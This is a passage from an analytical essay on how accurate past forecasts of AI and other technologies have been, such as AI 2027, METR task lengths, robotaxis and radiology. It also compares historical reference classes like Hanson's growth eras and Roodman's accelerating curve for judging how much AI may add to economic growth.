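AI researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, but AI has solved many lesser open problems, and few researchers expected even that so soon.

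Todd finds that company leaders were the main group that expected too much progress, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. He had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the conclusion. His comparison also covers only 18 months, a period when progress was unusually fast.

### What benchmarks and task lengths can show

The research organisation METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for a model METR tested in early 2026. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Over two years, it would grow 11-fold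 at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell which rate would continue, so he often forecast something in between.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A more basic problem is that a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and ordinary work can rarely be marked that way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than these charts imply. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

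This is a strong objection to treating a 16-hour score as two days of an employee's work. It doesn't make the forecasts of test scores any more accurate, because those forecasts were about the tests.

Faulty tests can also make progress look slower than it is. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was one of the few measures on which forecasters expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%. OpenAI later audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so even a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84%.

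### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario of self-improving AI published in April 2025, made unusually precise forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the forecast pace. They put overall progress at about 65% of that pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

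Results varied widely around the average. SWE-bench scores were forecast to rise 13 points by mid-2025 but rose only 2.5, while OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than forecast. Progress on the length of coding tasks was at 104% of the pace in the group's central model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% for 2025. The 65% is therefore a rough figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo also chose the method for grading their own work, although the one they chose gave the lower figure.

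One of the scenario's central claims, that AI will speed up AI research, now has some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

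Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive, yet progress only about doubled. They may have overestimated their gains, or slower parts of research may have limited overall progress. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Progress had seemed to be behind the scenario in February, but by November it looked ahead on one important measure. The group's model had also failed a test within three months, which is a reason to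 be cautious about the new forecasts they base on the same METR report.

### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives made by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that none of the 18 came true, either on time or later.

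Brooks grades strictly, because he counts a car as driverless only if no person helps it from a distance. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has staff who can tell a stuck car what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of its cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. A passenger in a car with nobody in the driver's seat may reasonably think the prediction has come true, several years late.

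By the looser standard, Brooks was too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that none would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032, but he accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looked much like this by the start of 2025. Most of his other predictions have held up, but many of them were only that something would not happen before a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens.

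Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks declared this correct in mid-2026, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten that year and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had opened in 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). At that growth rate, it would reach 50 around the middle of 2027. Waymo probably won't keep growing that fast, since it stopped driving on freeways in May after several safety incidents, but Brooks declared the prediction correct too early.

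Waymo's driverless ride service is growing fast but is still small. It gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), or about one ride a day for every 770 Californians. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

The executives were wrong first about what driverless cars could do, because unusual situations on real roads proved much harder to handle than they had expected. Driverless cars are therefore a poor example of a technology that worked on time but spread slowly.

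### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. That ten-year period ended in late 2026. AI can now match radiologists at spotting certain abnormalities, but hospitals still need radiologists.

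American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. That year, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

That narrower claim would not have justified his advice. In a study at three hospitals, radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and performing procedures. If AI did all the interpreting instantly, each radiologist could handle at most about 56% more patients. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if cheaper and faster readings led doctors to order 56% more scans.

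### Whether forecasters underestimate abilities and overestimate effects

These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate what it will change. The pattern fits the mathematics forecasts and Hinton's advice, and science-fiction writers similarly foresaw machines better than their effects. But this is still a hypothesis, and recent forecasts of AI's effects mostly contradict it. The figures below come from Todd and from Lifland and Kokotajlo.

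| Forecast of AI's effects | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most of the LEAP panel) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date OpenAI is worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
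| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Effect on GDP and employment by 2026 (most forecasters) | Not large | Not large so far |

Only the forecast of OpenAI's value was too optimistic, though Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit, so the forecasts closest to practical returns are those about GDP and employment. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in either, which was easy to predict over such a short period.

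Forecasts of abilities do not fit the pattern neatly either, since Simon and Newell and the car executives all expected too much of computers. Forecasters may instead expect too much of machines that must work in the physical world and too little of software. The hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts fit this explanation, but Simon and Newell's do not. Another possible explanation is that bold public claims usually come from optimists, whereas surveys also reach people who aren't seeking publicity. Hinton and the car executives spoke in public, while the institute's forecasters answered a survey.

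Choosing between these explanations would require many forecasts of both abilities and effects, made by the same people over the same period, and hardly anyone has scored forecasts of effects. State of AI Report, a yearly review that mixes technical, business and political predictions, graded its own ten predictions for 2025 and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four unsettled. The wrong one was about competition, where Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fade and they did not. These samples are too small to show a general bias in either direction.

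### Current forecasts of advanced AI

Experts still disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel answered months before METR published its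 findings about Anthropic.

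## Which past events AI should be compared with

Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive also disagree about what it would resemble. Someone who compares it with electricity might expect annual growth to rise by half a percentage point, while someone who compares it with the Industrial Revolution might expect the economy to double in weeks. Both are reasoning from earlier cases, which is called taking the outside view.

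### When the outside view works

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a curriculum specialist on the team how similar teams had done. The specialist recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) and note that the specialist's own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, although he already knew how similar teams had done.

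People who plan a project think of the steps they know about, and rarely of an illness, a quarrel or a loss of funding. Records of past projects include the delays such events caused. To use those records well, a forecaster needs a good number of cases that resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and has to pick them without looking at how they ended. This is easy for school courses but harder for AI, which fits at least four groups of past events that suggest very different outcomes.

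| Comparison | Examples | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted technologies | Concorde, nuclear power | Small effects, or effects much later than promised |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computing | Usually less than one extra point of growth a year, over decades |
| Changes of economic era | Farming, industry | Growth more than a hundred times as fast |
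| Sudden jumps in technical trends | Nuclear weapons, the transatlantic telegraph | A century's progress at once on some measure, with no particular economic effect |

The steamship Great Eastern, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, belongs in the first row. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

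A forecaster who groups AI with overpromoted technologies has already partly assumed that it will disappoint, because people mostly call a technology overpromoted after it has disappointed them. Promoters also made large claims for railways and the internet. A fair comparison group would include every technology that attracted great excitement, but nobody has a complete list.

General-purpose technologies are easier to identify, and economists have measured what several of them added to growth. Even the strongest had little visible effect on world output figures. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no acceleration he could attribute to any one technology. But people still had to do most of the work alongside steam engines, motors and computers, so the comparison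 will suit AI much less well if that stops being true than it does now.

### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson is also the main source for the comparison with farming and industry. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as three eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson estimates how long output took to double in each era, and adds the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier one.

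| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another era began and the speed-up resembled one of these, the next doubling time would be

$$D_{\text{next}} = \frac{6.3\ \text{years}}{\text{speed-up}}$$

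Dividing 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by the farming speed-up gives 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by the industrial one gives 2.3. Hanson calculates 2.1 weeks from the brain figure. He calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision depends on the equation he chose. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson estimated that figure by combining the output of an old and a new way of producing things as

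$$Y = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

where $x$ and $y$ each grow at their own steady rate. A large $a$ makes the change of era abrupt, and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. His best fit gives 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, so on this account the economy is still speeding up towards its industrial rate.

Hanson also tried adding four steadily growing terms. This fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but gave a range of about 18 days to four years for the next doubling time. Hanson's June 1998 announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had given a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, which describes the evidence better.

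His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum gives a week to a month. But dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by its speed-ups of 60 to 250 times gives roughly three weeks to three months.

Two tests against later data gave mixed results. Using only figures up to 1900, Hanson found that the four-term version would have predicted a 35-fold rise in world output during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The version he prefers would have predicted only a 22-fold rise, but it has since overestimated growth. It implies that output should have doubled within about 14 years of 2000, but Open Philanthropy reports that the doubling took until 2019.

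The evidence from prehistory is thin. Hanson has two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, and he assumes steady growth. If the last three doublings before farming instead happened within 40,000 years, after people developed language, hunters would have doubled their numbers about every 13,000 years, and growth under farming would have been only 15 times faster. The same speed-up today would give a doubling time of about five months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is more than ten times as long as Hanson's estimate.

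All these figures assume that a new era begins, and history gives little evidence of how likely that is. Two changes of era in two million years imply a chance of about one in 100,000 per decade. But Hanson counts 26 doublings of output over the same period, with nine in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If eras end after a certain amount of growth, and output now doubles about every 20 years, two changes in 26 doublings imply a chance of about 4% per decade.

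Counting doublings seems more sensible than counting years if bigger economies try out more new ideas. Hanson adds in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias) that roughly similar numbers of people lived in each era, which also favors counting doublings. But with only two changes to study, nobody can show which method is right.

The series also cannot show that AI would be the cause. Hanson argues separately that better farming, transport or energy could not speed up the whole economy so much, because each is a small part of it. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most human labour might do it. His forecast for AI therefore depends on the inside view as well as on the pattern of past eras. His own model of an economy with machine workers gave growth of around 40% a year, which implies doubling about every two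 years, far slower than every two weeks.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

The researcher David Roodman asked whether history needs separate eras at all. In his work for Open Philanthropy, he modelled world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 as one process in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, with random shocks along the way. Without the shocks, his figures imply that output follows roughly

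$$Y \propto \frac{1}{(2047 - t)^{1.8}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The yearly growth rate is then about $1.8/(2047 - t)$, or 1.2% in 1900, nearly 4% in 2000 and infinite in 2047. With the shocks included, 2047 is the median date for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Output cannot be infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect it to be. He takes the result as a sign that an economy whose growth causes more growth is unstable and could boom or collapse. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up, and the boom turned into a crash.

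Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to each date and simulating many possible paths to the next date. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of those paths. The four results since 1990 were all low relative to the simulated paths. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly from high to low. Vinding concludes that the fit is getting worse with time.

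The simplified formula has the same problem. It implies growth of about 8.5% in 2026, when the world economy was growing at roughly 3%. Earlier curves of this type also reached infinity too soon. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, partly as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. The best curve of this kind that Hanson could fit to world output reached infinity in 2004.

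Roodman's errors in the nineteenth century and since 1990 are in opposite directions, which suggests that growth rose in a step and then levelled off. This pattern fits Hanson's eras better than it fits a smooth acceleration. But the early figures are too poor to settle the matter. Many researchers use population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

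### Whether steady growth is the exception

People who take these patterns seriously reply that the recent steady growth may be a poor guide too. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the modern period has lasted only about 200 years, compared with roughly 10,000 since farming began. Someone in 1700 who relied on the previous few centuries would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Davidson concludes from this only that economists should give some probability to another large rise in growth if they don't know why it rose over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900.

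This is a good argument against treating explosive growth as impossible, but a weaker reason to expect it soon. The industrial era has lasted only two centuries, but output has already doubled more times in it than in the farming era. The modern figures are also far more reliable, and they come from economies with banks, patents and research laboratories like today's. They are surely the better guide for a forecast of the next five years. The longer history deserves more weight in a forecast of the next hundred, because the causes of growth have much more time to change over a century.

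### Sudden jumps in technology

A technology can also leap ahead without any change in the growth of the whole economy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such leaps by counting how many years of ordinary progress had arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, the measure has gained 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

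AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new result broke with it.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Large jumps | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

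Ten events caused the 14 large and robust jumps. These events include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the Great Eastern, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or 1% in a decade. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps.

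The size of a jump depends heavily on what the researchers measured. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a jump of 2,085 years' progress in the speed of sending a short message. But Grace notes that it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per kilogram but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that cost doesn't explain the jump away, because what mattered was that physics allowed such a powerful bomb at all. That is right about war, but a mining company that wanted cheap explosives would have cared more about cost.

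Jumps were also more common in measures that people care less about. Sixteen measures of a product's features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Penicillin caused no jump in progress against American syphilis deaths, which were already falling fast. A large technical jump is therefore weak evidence of large practical returns, which can also occur without one.

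The survey covered only two measures of AI, and neither jumped. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 system that persuaded many researchers to use neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered just two years. These results are some evidence for steady progress on test scores, but they are too few and too old to rule out a jump in what AI can do.

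Steady progress can have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one could, the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. Similarly, an AI system might improve gradually at every part of a job but become able to do the whole job only at the end. Someone who tracked its progress on each part could foresee this, just as someone who tracked the range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the 1919 jump.

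### Causes or patterns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that forecasters should study what causes growth instead of looking for similar events in history. The main objection to relying on past patterns is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern can fail when its causes change. For example, a town that has stayed dry for fifty years behind a flood wall may flood if the council knocks down the wall.

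Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the value of knowing the causes of a trend. Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each stage the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Anyone who looked only at the graph would have expected the same after the next pull. But Fermi had calculated that after that pull each neutron would lead, on average, to slightly more than one new neutron, so the number would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until he stopped the reaction.

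Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger or faster brains, but an AI system could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software. He therefore thinks AI progress could be far faster than anything in economic history.

A change in causes is a good reason to distrust the old pattern, but it doesn't show what will replace it. Fermi could measure how uranium behaved. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve an AI system, and he presents his question as an open problem. The economist William Nordhaus tried to make some progress on it with data in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015). In his model, growth could accelerate without limit if information could easily replace other inputs, and his tests suggested that such acceleration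 was not near. His data predate today's AI, but anyone could repeat the tests with newer figures.

In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson defends using historical data because earlier changes of era are among the few concrete guides available. He thinks it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns that exist. Yudkowsky's objection is also weaker against Hanson than it first seems, because Hanson's cases are themselves occasions when the causes of growth changed and the old rate stopped applying. The objection is stronger against someone who assumes that growth will stay near 3% because it has been near 3% for decades.

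Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains that the phrase "outside view" has come to cover too many methods. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists uses that include extending a trend, trusting a survey of experts, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The danger is that people will trust an intuition because it shares a name with a method that works well for curriculum teams.

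Kokotajlo recommends naming the specific method a forecast uses. Hanson's two changes of era are too few for a real reference class, so his forecast is an analogy combined with an extrapolation. Roodman extends a trend. The AI Impacts survey comes closest to proper reference-class forecasting, although its cases are not a random sample and it provides the least information about economic growth.

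### Combining the comparisons

A forecaster who can't choose one comparison can give each some weight. For example, they might assign a 55% chance that AI adds nothing to yearly growth, a 40% chance that it adds 0.75 percentage points, much like an earlier general-purpose technology, and a 5% chance that it adds 30 points. No study supports these specific weights, which are only an illustration.

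| Growth added by AI | Weight | Contribution to the mean | Weight after new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0 points | 48% |
| 0.75 points a year | 40% | 0.3 points | 35% |
| 30 points a year | 5% | 1.5 points | 17% |

The median is zero, because more than half of the probability is on no added growth. The mean is 1.8 points, and most of it comes from the case the forecaster thinks least likely. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore seem to disagree completely if one reports the median and the other reports the mean. Neither number describes the future well, and none of the three cases has growth rising by 1.8 points.

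The last column shows what happens if the forecaster sees evidence that is four times as likely in the 30-point case as in either of the others. The new weight on that case is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 4}{0.05 \times 4 + 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

The mean rises to about 5.5 points and the median to 0.75. Such evidence might be robots building most of the parts for new robots. Higher chatbot sales would move the weights much less, because someone who expected only modest gains would also have expected those sales.

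The mean depends heavily on the smallest weight. If the forecaster had started with 1% on the 30-point case instead of 5%, and moved the difference to no added growth, the mean would have been 0.6 points instead of 1.8. The historical record cannot reliably distinguish between 1% and 5%.

### Why people who agree on the history plan differently

People who accept the same weights may still have good reasons to act differently. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a tax system that relies less on wages, which would save it $30 billion if explosive growth came. At a 5% chance of such growth, the expected saving is $1.5 billion, so the spending is worthwhile even though the government will probably never need the new system. A baker deciding whether to renew a three-year lease might accept the same 5% and ignore it, because nothing she could do now would help much if explosive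 growth came.

Some people give priority to scenarios of very fast growth because the stakes seem higher. Vinding argues that this priority should not raise anyone's estimate of how likely those scenarios are. He also questions the priority itself, since slow growth would leave people more time to learn and to influence what happens.

Plans also depend on how easily people can change them. A software company that rents its computers by the month can wait for better evidence and adjust. An electricity company has to decide now whether to build a power station that will take years to finish and decades to pay for itself, so it has to judge which comparison is right before the evidence arrives.
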